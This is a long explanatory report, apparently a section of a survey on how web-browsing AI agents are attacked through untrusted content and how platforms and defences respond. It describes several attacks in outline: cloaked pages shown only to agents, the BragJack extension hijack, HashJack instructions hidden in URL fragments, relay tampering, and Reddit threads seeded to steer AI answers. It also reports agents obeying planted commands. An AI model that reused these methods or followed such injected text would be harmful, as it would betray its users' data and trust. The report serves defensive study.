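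TIME began selling these advertisements on 28 July, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). TIME serves them to the roughly 70 agents it admits, and the first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. TIME labels the advertisements as sponsored, but Perplexity, which licenses TIME's articles, called them deceptive.

The advertisers hope to change the answers models give people. Goodhart, speaking for the advertising firm involved, told Digiday that a change in ChatGPT's answers about a brand would be worth more than any single campaign. Fast Company Middle East points out that the sponsorship label may be lost when a model blends the advertisement into an answer, and no settled standard requires AI systems to preserve it. Without the label, the user would see a bank's marketing presented as TIME's reporting.

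Site owners can sell their ability to show agents a separate page. An advertiser who normally could not do this can now pay TIME to do it, though labelled advertising is not an attack in the same sense as a stolen password.

#### How common separate pages are

Tests for cloaking are easy to misread. API Evangelist (2026) first concluded that TIME was blocking OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, because requests under their names returned an error. But requests under the same names from different software returned the pages with advertisements. Ordinary pages also change between visits, as headlines and advertisements rotate.

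Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tried to separate deliberate differences from these accidents. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 names, including those of AI agents. They compared each result with several visits as Chrome to the same page, changing only the User-Agent string. Requests identifying as ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, were refused on 21 percent and received an altered page on 5 percent.

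Most of the alterations had nothing to do with AI. Sites altered pages 3.2 to 4.6 percent of the time for the various AI names and 2.9 percent of the time for an invented bot. After checking the differences by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. Two offered documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, had a bank's sponsored text, which matches the reports about TIME.

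Hostile cloaking therefore seems rare on popular sites, though a criminal would more likely use an obscure one. The researchers also could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses, so they would have missed most pages shown only to visitors from those addresses. When a site did replace the main text, agents' answers to users often changed in important ways. The share of pages where this happened was 31 to 60 percentage points higher than ordinary variation would explain, depending on the model.

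Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that an AI search tool should fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag text that appears only in the first copy. This would expose a site that relies on the User-Agent string to identify agents, but a site that recognises the agent's network address could send the altered page both times.

### What encryption prevents

Almost all web traffic now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used by "https" addresses. TLS prevents others on the route from reading the data and lets the receiver detect any change. It also requires the server to present a certificate showing that it controls the domain. Someone who runs a café's Wi-Fi network therefore cannot add a sentence to a shop's review on its way to an agent, though they can block the agent's connection to the shop and can usually tell which shop it is.

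TLS protects data only between the two ends of a connection. An agent typically has one connection to the website and another to the company that runs its model, and the text is readable wherever one connection ends and the next begins. Encryption also doesn't make content trustworthy, since a planted review passes through TLS unchanged.

#### Browser extensions

An extension runs inside the browser, where the page is already decrypted. In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which one extension took over the AI features of five browser products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the weakness they share. Each product has a browser component that can perform actions such as viewing the screen or clicking, while the model runs on the vendor's servers. The component accepts commands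 only from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

The extension used two common permissions, one to change web pages and another to change the browser's network traffic, to place its own code in the trusted page. That code sent the component commands as if they came from the vendor. In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could control the agent. It could also read files on the computer through Chrome and Comet, and switch on the camera and microphone through Chrome. In one demonstration described in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker.

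Training a model to resist injections does little against this attack. A planted comment works only if the model treats a stranger's words as a command, but BragJack's extension supplies the whole command through the channel the vendor uses, so the agent has no untrusted text to reject.

The attack requires the victim to have installed the extension, and Forever Security reported only demonstrations. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July. The findings about the other three products rest on Forever Security's account.

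Attackers can realistically get a malicious extension onto people's computers, however. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, August 2026) described 18 such extensions for Chrome and one for Edge. The security company LayerX found that an extension could command Claude in Chrome without any special permissions, and it says that Anthropic's fix was only partial. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX had earlier shown that extensions could tamper with several ordinary chatbots, an attack it named "man-in-the-prompt".

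#### Services that relay the traffic

Many agents connect to their model through an intermediary. A developer may use a service that forwards requests to several AI companies, or an employer may inspect staff traffic for leaks. The intermediary ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so it can read everything that passes between the agent and the model.

A dishonest or hacked relay could change a review before the model reads it. It could also change the model's answer, so that the agent runs a command the model did not generate. Better judgement by the model could help against the first attack but not the second. The agent could detect a changed answer if the AI company signed each answer with a secret key and the agent checked the signature.

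Websites also use relays called content delivery networks, which store and deliver their pages and usually decrypt the traffic to do so. Chen, Chen and Karray found that two of these networks, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49 percent of the sites in their study and accounted for 75 percent of the refusals of AI agents. Refusing agents is a legitimate service to site owners, but it shows that a few intermediary companies can already determine what agents receive from thousands of sites.

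An attacker can also interfere on the user's own computer. In Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026), a researcher who had already gained control of a machine replaced the replies that tools sent to Claude Desktop and showed the agent browser tabs that did not exist. Someone with that much access can steal files without an agent's help, but ToolJack also lets them deceive the user through an assistant the user trusts.

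### A crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses

Most of the evidence on these attackers comes from experiments, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for injections already on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed them in groups and individually, and confirmed 12,075 injections.

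| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of hosted material, such as job posts and listings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and similar posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

The confirmed injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the search, or about one in 87,000.

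A site operator can add the same line to every page with one setting, so the injection counts don't show that operators are 45 times as dangerous as commenters. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Counting hosts instead of injections raises the commenters' share from 1.8 to 28 percent.

The search also missed the kinds of attack that suit an account holder best. It looked for known forms of command, so it would not have found a false report of danger at a diving centre or a sentence praising an invented dating app. It could not detect text in images, and it mostly missed languages other than English. Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, which leaves out mailboxes, private messages and much of social media. The search would also have missed cloaked pages if the site sent the archive's crawler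 a harmless copy.

Most of the injections that it did find were not meant to harm an agent's user. The researchers sorted these by purpose together with 3,312 more from two search engines for internet-connected servers, making 15,387 in all. Some had more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyright, or deter social media bots | 4,093 |
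| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Improve the reputation of a person, product or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the garbage group as offensive, but its main targets are scrapers, programs that copy websites' content. The most common injection overall is a request for random numbers. A site owner who plants it probably wants to spoil a scraper's data, and an ordinary user who encountered it would at worst get a useless summary.

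Few of the injections work. The researchers tried 100 of them on 13 models that had to summarise the page. Models given plain text obeyed 3.9 percent of the time, and the small models among them 8 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent when the models received the page's code, which often shows that the text is hidden. Commercial models of undisclosed size obeyed in only five of 800 runs. The tests covered only one-step summaries, so they do not show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

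A fair ranking of attackers would have to weight each injection by how often agents read it, how often they act on it and how much the action harms the victim, because one comment in a popular thread may matter more than a thousand pages that no agent visits. The crawl measures none of these factors for agents in use.

### Attacks on sites that agents trust

Account holders are the weakest attackers, and the main reason to worry about them is that their text appears on sites that agents may be allowed to visit. Some organisations give their agents an allowlist of sites they may visit. A sensible list would exclude a domain registered last week, which would block most site-owner attackers. But if the list includes Reddit or GitHub, agents can also read whatever strangers have written there. As the list blocks more hostile sites, account holders will make up a larger share of the remaining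 attacks.

The crawl partly supports this argument. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, so many of the site operators' injections are probably on sites that agents rarely visit. By contrast, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that research agents return to the same few Reddit threads for many different questions. A trusted site may also hold the user's login and private messages, which a new hostile site does not have.

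A trusted domain helps the attacker's text reach the model, but it does not make the model treat the text as true. The text may sit among dozens of other comments, some of which may contradict it, and moderators may remove it. An attacker who controls the site doesn't face either problem.

Agents can also encounter site-owner powers on trusted domains. A poisoned software library, as in the Environmental Injection Attack, could run its code on an honest shop's checkout page, and TIME's pages for agents come from a domain that many allowlists would include. An attacker with these powers is more dangerous than a commenter in nearly every way, and could defeat defences that assume the site correctly reports who wrote what. But poisoning a library takes far more effort than posting a comment. An agent confined to well-known sites will therefore probably face more attacks from account holders,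 but suffer more damage from each successful attack by someone who controls the page. An agent that browses the open web routinely encounters hostile site owners.

### Posts that lead an agent to a hostile page

An account holder who can post a link can use both a trusted domain and a page they control. The post appears on the trusted site and gives the agent a reason to open a link to the attacker's own site, where the attacker can use forms, scripts and hidden text. The calendar invitation that sent Comet to Zenity Labs' website worked this way, as did MUZZLE's forum reply with its fake verification page.

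Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity Labs researchers turned five AI browsers against their users at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. According to the article, a link under a social media post could be enough, because the agent opened it without the victim having to click.

Trail of Bits compares some attacks on browser agents to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites can reject such requests by checking where they came from. A hijacked agent is harder to detect this way, because it can open the other site and use its buttons just as the user would.

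A link also restores two abilities that the attacker lacks with a comment alone. The attacker can send each person a different link, which makes it possible to tell victims apart and show each one a different page. The attacker can also cloak the page, so that a moderator who checks the link sees a harmless article while an agent sees instructions. The comment itself might not break any of the platform's rules.

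The attack has an extra step that can fail, because the agent has to leave the trusted site. An allowlist or a rule against following links in strangers' posts would stop it there, but the agent would then miss useful links to product tests and manuals.

The HashJack attack bypasses the allowlist by using a link to a legitimate site. According to Ynetnews' *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites*, researchers at the security company Cato Networks put instructions in the fragment, the part of a web address after the "#" sign. The page is genuine, but an assistant that reads the whole address also reads the instructions. The attack affected Gemini, Copilot and Comet. The site cannot filter out the instructions because browsers never send the fragment to the server. The model rarely needs the fragment, so the agent's developer can remove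 it before passing the address to the model.

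## What platforms can catch before an agent reads it

A platform stores every comment, so it can remove one before an agent reads it. Triedman told 404 Media that research agents increasingly rely on the judgment of Reddit's volunteer moderators and Wikipedia's editors. In 2026 the moderators of one Reddit forum changed their rules because they believed companies were writing posts to influence AI answers.

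### What the supplement moderators saw

The forum, r/biohackers, covers supplements and experimental drugs. In late May its moderators announced limits on posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that companies often sell without drug approval. "Companies are using us for AEO", they wrote, meaning AI-engine optimisation, or writing content so that AI tools will repeat it. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy AI use on the forum.

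PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes two tactics the moderators had noticed. In the simpler one, company accounts or paid individuals recommend a product in the comments, which one moderator considered ordinary marketing. In the other, an agency posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The thread attracts replies, which the moderator believes makes AI tools more likely to use it. Brands then add mentions of their products in carefully chosen places. The accounts often have a history of posts on unrelated topics, built up in advance to avoid suspicion.

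A moderator later gave 404 Media an example. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. Once the thread had replies, the poster added a link to the app, claiming that people kept asking about it. The moderators, who believe that the app's creators wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

The moderators inferred all this from patterns of posting. Their account is good evidence of covert marketing, but it doesn't show that any of these threads changed an AI answer.

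Koebler reports that the moderators first tried Reddit's own tools, then restricted both topics to weekly "megathreads" so discussion could continue in one place that was easier to watch. But older threads stay up, and the attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated adds a comment to an existing thread. A ban on new posts would not prevent this attack unless moderators also locked the old threads.

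It is not clear whether the change worked, because Koebler's article appeared about a week after the announcement and no later figures seem to be public. Zhang and colleagues present the change as a response to publicity about their study, but in their post the moderators blamed the spam, and 404 Media covered the restrictions a week before it covered the study.

### What a platform knows about an account

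An agent reading a comment sees the text, a username and perhaps a date and a score. The platform can also see how old the account is, when it posts, which devices and network addresses it uses, and which products it keeps mentioning. Two accounts that recommend the same peptide may look independent to an agent even when the platform's login records show that both use the same phone.

Evidence from the review site Yelp suggests that reviewers' behaviour is more useful than their text for identifying suspicious reviews. Yelp filters out reviews it distrusts but keeps its method secret. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to predict which reviews Yelp had filtered. Reviewers' behaviour predicted this very well, and the wording of the reviews did so less well. The researchers concluded that Yelp's filter seemed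 to respond to abnormal posting behaviour.

That result is partly circular, because if Yelp's filter relies on behaviour, then behaviour will predict its decisions whether or not the filtered reviews are fake. McGee reports in *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* that Yelp has acknowledged missing some fakes and filtering some genuine reviews. The study is therefore better evidence of how Yelp filtered reviews than of how to identify a fake.

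Later detectors analyze groups of accounts. As Zendel and colleagues explain, some flag accounts that review the same items within the same short period. Others build a graph that connects reviews by the same user or of the same product, which can expose a fraudster whose individual reviews look normal. An agent that reads one page at a time has too little data to do either.

People outside the platform have the same problem. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six knife forums. The 5 percent of accounts with the most brand mentions wrote 31 percent of one brand's mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. But on average those accounts were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 forums, much like a comparison group. They could belong to paid promoters or to enthusiasts who like the brand's knives.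 A platform could check whether the accounts share devices, but that would not reveal a payment made elsewhere.

Reddit has also made this kind of manual checking harder. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) reports that users can now hide their posting history, and that moderators have seen bot farms exploit the feature.

### How much Reddit removes

Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour, starting when someone creates an account. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. PPC Land adds that Reddit prevents 23 million views of spam and revokes 2 million fake votes each day.

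Reddit also says that users saw 20 percent less spam. The Star reports this as a drop from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports it as a drop from the previous three months. The totals include only what Reddit caught, so they don't measure how much it missed.

A covert experiment gives a rough idea of the share that gets through. Researchers set up 34 accounts to post AI-written arguments in another Reddit forum, r/changemyview, without telling its users. Within two weeks, 21 of the accounts had been shadow-banned, so they could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 carried on, and the forum's moderators counted about 1,700 comments in total. The accounts argued about opinions rather than selling anything, so the share that gets through could be quite different for product recommendations.

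Reddit's volunteer moderators made more than 52 percent of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. In August 2026, Reddit gave more of them access to an AI tool called Rules Hub (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). Reddit was also restricting what people can see without logging in. That could keep some agents from reading planted comments, but not agents from companies such as Google and OpenAI, which pay for Reddit's data.

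### What each tool can stop

Researchers do not seem to have tested the usual moderation tools against attacks on agents, so the judgements in the table are based on how the attacks work.

| Tool | Hijacking comment | Steering review |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Usually stops it, if the reviewer can see the command | Rarely stops it |
| Stripping hidden characters and formatting | Does not stop it, but lets people see it | No effect |
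| Limits on new accounts | Delay it | Delay it, and make a group of fake reviewers more expensive |
| Removal after publication | Stops it only if no agent has read it | Stops it only if no agent has read it |
| Lower ranking | Makes exposure less likely | Makes exposure less likely |

Of these tools, only review before publication could reliably have protected Cline, whose agent started as soon as anyone opened an issue. But reviewing every post would be impractical on a busy forum. Users of r/changemyview write about 7,000 posts a day, and a discussion cannot work if each reply has to wait for approval.

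Removing hidden text offers limited protection. If Reddit had banned spoiler tags, other readers could have seen and reported the commands in Brave's test comment, but Comet's assistant would still have received them. The suspicious issue title in the Cline case was already visible. False reviews don't need hidden text either, because they are meant to look like other reviews.

Attackers can get around limits on new accounts by buying old ones. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* quotes a marketer who recommended buying "an aged Reddit account with a lot of trust" for obviously commercial comments. An attacker may need only one such account to hijack an agent, but steering an agent with reviews often takes several, which costs more and leaves more connections between accounts for the platform to find.

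When a platform is unsure whether a post is an attack, it can rank the post lower instead of removing it, so a wrongly suspected user's post stays up. This works only if the agent stops reading before it reaches the post, and attackers can use fake votes to push the post back up.

### Screening posts for injections

Reddit screens text for prompt injection to protect its own AI products. In *How Reddit built a LLM guardrails platform*, Akiri and Raithel describe a service that checks for injections and other unsafe inputs "before they reach downstream language models". It can block an input, and it nearly always responds in under 25 milliseconds. Checking every public post for commands aimed at other companies' agents would be a much larger task, and no major platform appears to have announced doing so.

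Technology to detect injections exists, and removing one post would protect every agent that might have read it. But injections are rare, which makes screening for them difficult. Akiri and Raithel report an F1 score of 0.97, a measure that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, a detector could achieve that score by catching 97 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagging 3 percent of the harmless texts.

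Suppose a platform ran such a detector on a million posts, of which 100 contained an injection:

- injections caught: 100 × 97% = 97
- harmless posts flagged: 999,900 × 3% ≈ 30,000

The platform would flag about 300 harmless posts for each injection. Some would probably be discussions of prompt injection that quote an example. Reddit's detector may do much better on ordinary posts, but its F1 score alone isn't enough to tell. A platform could reduce the harm by having a person review flagged posts, or by combining the detector's score with information about the account.

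A more accurate injection detector would still miss most attempts to steer agents, because false reviews like those Zendel and colleagues planted contain no command to detect.

### Posts that last long enough

A planted post doesn't have to stay up for long to be cited. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of those posts. Ahmed kept publishing "so that even if it gets removed, there's new content that can get cited."

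In a similar but larger case, the marketing company OtterlyAI created four Reddit forums for a 60-day experiment and generated the activity in them itself. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) says that Reddit eventually removed all four for content manipulation, along with 240 posts. By then, AI answers had cited the forums 474 times. OtterlyAI had published its method, which may have helped Reddit find the forums, so they might have lasted longer if the company had been more secretive.

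False content may go unnoticed for far longer on smaller sites. Zhang and colleagues cite one editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

Moderators also have trouble recognising the posts they want to remove. According to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), Reddit's spam policy prohibits "repeated or unsolicited mass engagement", but a single 13-word recommendation is neither repeated nor mass engagement. Reddit also bans inauthentic content, but moderators can enforce that ban against a paid comment only if they can tell it was paid for. Stricter enforcement would also remove more honest recommendations. The r/biohackers moderator who described the work as "pattern recognition" called the risk of over-moderation "very real". The megathreads also restrict honest users, who can no longer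 start their own thread about a peptide.

Private messages are even harder to police, because no other users see them and the platform can't read them if they are end-to-end encrypted. The platform can still notice a new account that contacts thousands of strangers, but that doesn't help against an attacker who sends a single message to one chosen victim.

### What the law requires

Fake-review laws apply mainly to businesses, and they differ in what they ask of the sites that publish reviews.

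The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bars businesses from writing or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product, and from buying reviews they should know are fake. A site that only hosts other people's reviews has no general duty under the rule to look for fakes.

The United Kingdom has gone further since April 2025, when the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 began to ban businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and from hiding that a reviewer received an incentive. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones.

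The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements to promote products. A trader that gives access to reviews must explain whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. If it claims that they do, it must take reasonable steps to verify this.

None of these provisions mentions AI agents, but a false review generally breaks them by misrepresenting the reviewer's experience. A diving centre that invents an accident at a competitor is still liable if it wrote the review for a chatbot. The US rule covers Reddit comments less clearly, because it defines a consumer review as one published on a site at least partly dedicated to reviews. A paid comment could still count as a testimonial, which the rule defines by what consumers are likely to believe. That definition would be hard to apply to text that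 only an agent can see.

Fake-review laws usually don't cover comments written to hijack an agent. For example, a GitHub issue with instructions for an agent to install a package contains no claim about anyone's experience as a customer, so prosecutors would more likely use computer misuse laws.

A regulator also has to find out who paid for a comment. The r/biohackers moderators could only guess from the posts, so an investigation would probably have to start with Reddit's account records.

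## Labels that tell an agent who wrote what

A platform that cannot remove every planted post can still tell agents which text on a page came from strangers, because it stored each post under an account. It can do this with a provenance label, a mark stating who wrote a piece of content. The label can show where text came from, but not whether the text is true or safe to act on.

### What existing labels establish

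Email has long had provenance labels. Three standards work together:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sender against it.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature, so the receiver can detect changes to the signed parts of a message.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiver checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

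These checks make it hard to forge an email from a bank's exact domain. They don't stop an attacker who opens a genuine Gmail account under a colleague's name, because they verify only the domain. An email like the one in EchoLeak could pass all three.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested agents on emails from lookalike addresses, among other attacks. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks in a set chosen to be hard. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both from lookalike senders, and sent a sales report to the impostor instead of the colleague. The researchers' defence compares addresses with the user's contact book, so the agent can check whether an address belongs to someone the user knows.

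The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of how an image, video or audio file was made. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. But a seller could photograph a product next to a printed bestseller badge, and the record would correctly show that a camera took the picture without showing whether the product is a bestseller. A screenshot doesn't include the original file's record, so a missing record proves little.

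Weekly (2026) proposed a related label for parts of a web page, with four values ranging from no AI involvement to fully autonomous generation. The label describes AI's role in producing the text, not whether a stranger wrote it. A false review typed by a person would have the same label as an honest one typed by a person.

The link attribute rel="ugc" comes closer to what an agent needs. Google introduced it in 2019 so that sites could identify links in user-generated content and its search engine could give those links less weight. The blogging software WordPress adds it to links in comments automatically, so many site owners use it without any effort. But it marks only the link, so a false report about a diving centre would have no mark if it contained no links.

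### Proposals for marking strangers' text

In 2026 several groups proposed labels specifically for agents. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer tools to agents in the browser, such as a function that returns a product's reviews. Google asks developers to consider adding an "untrustedContentHint" label to any tool that returns user-generated content (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

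In separate guidance for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends marking such output clearly, telling the model not to follow commands in it and running classifiers on it. Attackers in the LLMail-Inject contest sometimes defeated similar defences. The label helps an agent apply these defences in the right place, but the model still reads the stranger's text.

WebMCP is also far from settled. In August, architecture, privacy and security reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had not yet given their opinions, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). In W3C TAG's *Incubation*, a record of the architecture group's discussion, one participant reports that the WebKit project, which develops the engine behind Apple's Safari, is "very against this".

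The Model Context Protocol already lets servers attach hints to their tools, such as a warning that a tool can delete data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes five proposals for additional hints, including trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI. It warns that a dishonest server can give false hints and that hints don't enforce anything. But when hints are accurate, the program running the agent can act on them, for example by requiring approval for any action that sends data out after a tool has returned untrusted text.

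The project has not decided whether tools' individual responses should have labels too. This matters for user-generated content because a tool that reads GitHub issues may return a maintainer's words in one response and a stranger's in the next, and a fixed label on the tool would be the same for both.

*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes a file that covers a whole site. The site's owner can use it to declare that the content is the owner's own or has been reviewed, and is not user-generated. A site that publishes comments without reviewing them must not make this claim. Reddit therefore could not make it, and the file would not help an agent tell Reddit's menus from a stranger's comment.

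### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), the defence that Nikolić and colleagues tested with their strengthened WASP attacks, enforces labels outside the model. It uses the DOM, the tree of elements from which a browser builds a web page:

1. The site's owner labels every element whose content the owner cannot vouch for.
2. Before the agent sees the page, a script replaces each of these elements with a numbered placeholder.
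3. If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it asks a question about it and specifies what type of answer it wants.
4. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the hidden text and answers.
5. The program passes on the answer only if it is a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list of up to ten options that the agent supplied.

Alice's agent would see a placeholder instead of the review containing the instruction to post her card details. It could ask how many stars the reviewer gave and receive the number 5, but no permitted answer can contain the attacker's command.

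#### The honest-site assumption

UCM assumes that the site's owner does not attack the agent. A malicious owner could leave an injection unlabelled, and the agent would read it as the site's own text.

Nikolić and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. They also argue that a malicious page is unsafe to visit whatever the agent does. This argument is weaker, because an ordinary browser keeps a malicious page away from the user's mailbox, whereas a hijacked agent may open the mailbox. Still, the assumption does no harm when the attacker is an account holder.

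Labelling a site takes little work. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed 15 to 30 selectors for each. A selector is a pattern that matches all elements of one kind, so one selector can cover every comment on a site.

#### Usefulness, cost and attacks

To test how masking affects task completion and cost, the researchers built ten websites, including a shop, a bank and a forum, and wrote 100 tasks, half of which required information from hidden text. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the typical cost per task to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original, but about 15 percent of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less irrelevant content to process.

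They also tried 41 kinds of task on a working copy of GitLab. Most still worked, but four needed free text that UCM does not let through, such as the names of a project's top contributors. The agents regained full performance when the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved.

None of the strengthened attacks succeeded against UCM, because its design kept the agent from seeing the planted text. Without a defence, 17 percent succeeded. A more informative test left only the element containing the injection unlabelled. That one missing label removed the guarantee, and the attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time (±5 points), about as often as with a simple warning in the prompt.

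### Labels inferred without the site's help

Most sites do not label anything for agents yet, so Nikolić and colleagues also had a model write the selectors. They replaced all the text on the page with a note of its length so an attacker's words could not influence the labelling. The model had to infer from the page's structure which parts strangers had written.

The researchers compared the model's choices with their own labels. The percentages are out of all the element types that the model or the researchers marked as untrusted.

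| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

Seip and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the same method on 115 captured web pages. It left 36.7 percent of strangers' free text visible with one model and 44.1 percent with another. They counted every visible piece of text, whereas Nikolić and colleagues counted kinds of element, and one kind can appear hundreds of times on a page. They also used more sites, different models and a broader definition of untrusted text. Their system competes with UCM, but even the lower figure for GitLab is too high to guarantee protection, because an attacker needs only one exposed element.

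Their system, SA-CUA, hides the whole screen by default and reveals only what its rules identify as the operator's own content. In the test, it exposed none of the strangers' free text, but it hid 56 to 77 percent of the operators' content on the same web pages. On 99 of the tasks written for UCM, it completed about half, while an agent with no defence completed about 91 percent.

With SA-CUA, a missing rule makes a site harder to use, while with UCM, a missing label exposes the agent to attack. The first error is clearly preferable for a bank transfer, but someone comparing holiday flats may give up on an agent that cannot see most of the page. Villa and colleagues' defence, Prismata, also derives its labels without the site's help.

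### A false "yes"

An answer can have a permitted type and still be wrong. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks an agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it checks each one in turn by asking a quarantined model whether it is "dotfiles". If an attacker's project has a name that tricks the model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project.

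This attack is difficult because the attacker must guess the task, get a project onto the user's list and deceive the model using only the project's name. The researchers suggest asking about all the projects at once, since two positive answers would be a sign of tampering.

A false review can mislead an agent even if the quarantined model reads it correctly. Suppose a user wants a diving centre with no safety problems, and a competitor has posted a review describing an invented accident. The agent asks the quarantined model whether the review reports a hazard, and the model correctly answers yes. The agent may then reject the centre, as undefended agents usually did in *Voluntary Servitude*. Seip and colleagues make the general point that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent.

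UCM limits how far one review's influence can spread. The quarantined model examines each element separately, so a command hidden in one review cannot change its answers about the others. An attacker would have to write a large share of the reviews to shift an overall assessment reliably. The agent would also learn only that, say, one review in 120 reports a hazard, and would not read a vivid story about an abandoned family. That might make it less likely to overreact, although nobody appears to have tested this.

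SA-CUA checks a value against an independent source before the agent can act on it. In one example, a user wants a software package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a package name in a forum post. Without looking at the post, SA-CUA uses trusted sources to work out what to expect, then checks the name against that. No attack succeeded in 78 tasks where an attacker had substituted a false value, such as a wrong address or a malicious package. Without a defence, 38.5 to 43.6 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

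Package names and email addresses are easy to check because someone else has recorded them, but there may be no independent record of what happened on a dive. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem arises when a user asks an agent to buy a laptop that meets some requirement, because the seller is often the only source of the information needed to check that requirement.

### Tracking who may receive each piece of data

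UCM tracks who wrote each piece of text but has no rule about where private data may go. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds such a rule. Zverev was also a lead author of UCM.

In SPIDES, the user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements on their pages. Each label records whether the operator vouches for the content and which parties may receive it. SPIDES ignores labels from all other sites and treats their content as untrusted.

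The researchers illustrate this with a shop page that offers a pair of earbuds:

| Element | Does the shop vouch for it? | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes | Anyone |
| Latest review | No | Anyone |
| User's saved card number | Yes | The user and the shop |

At first, the agent sees the name and price, with placeholders for the review and the card number. If the user has only asked for the earbuds, the agent can buy them by using the card's placeholder and clicking the buy button. It doesn't need to read the review, and SPIDES does not interrupt the user.

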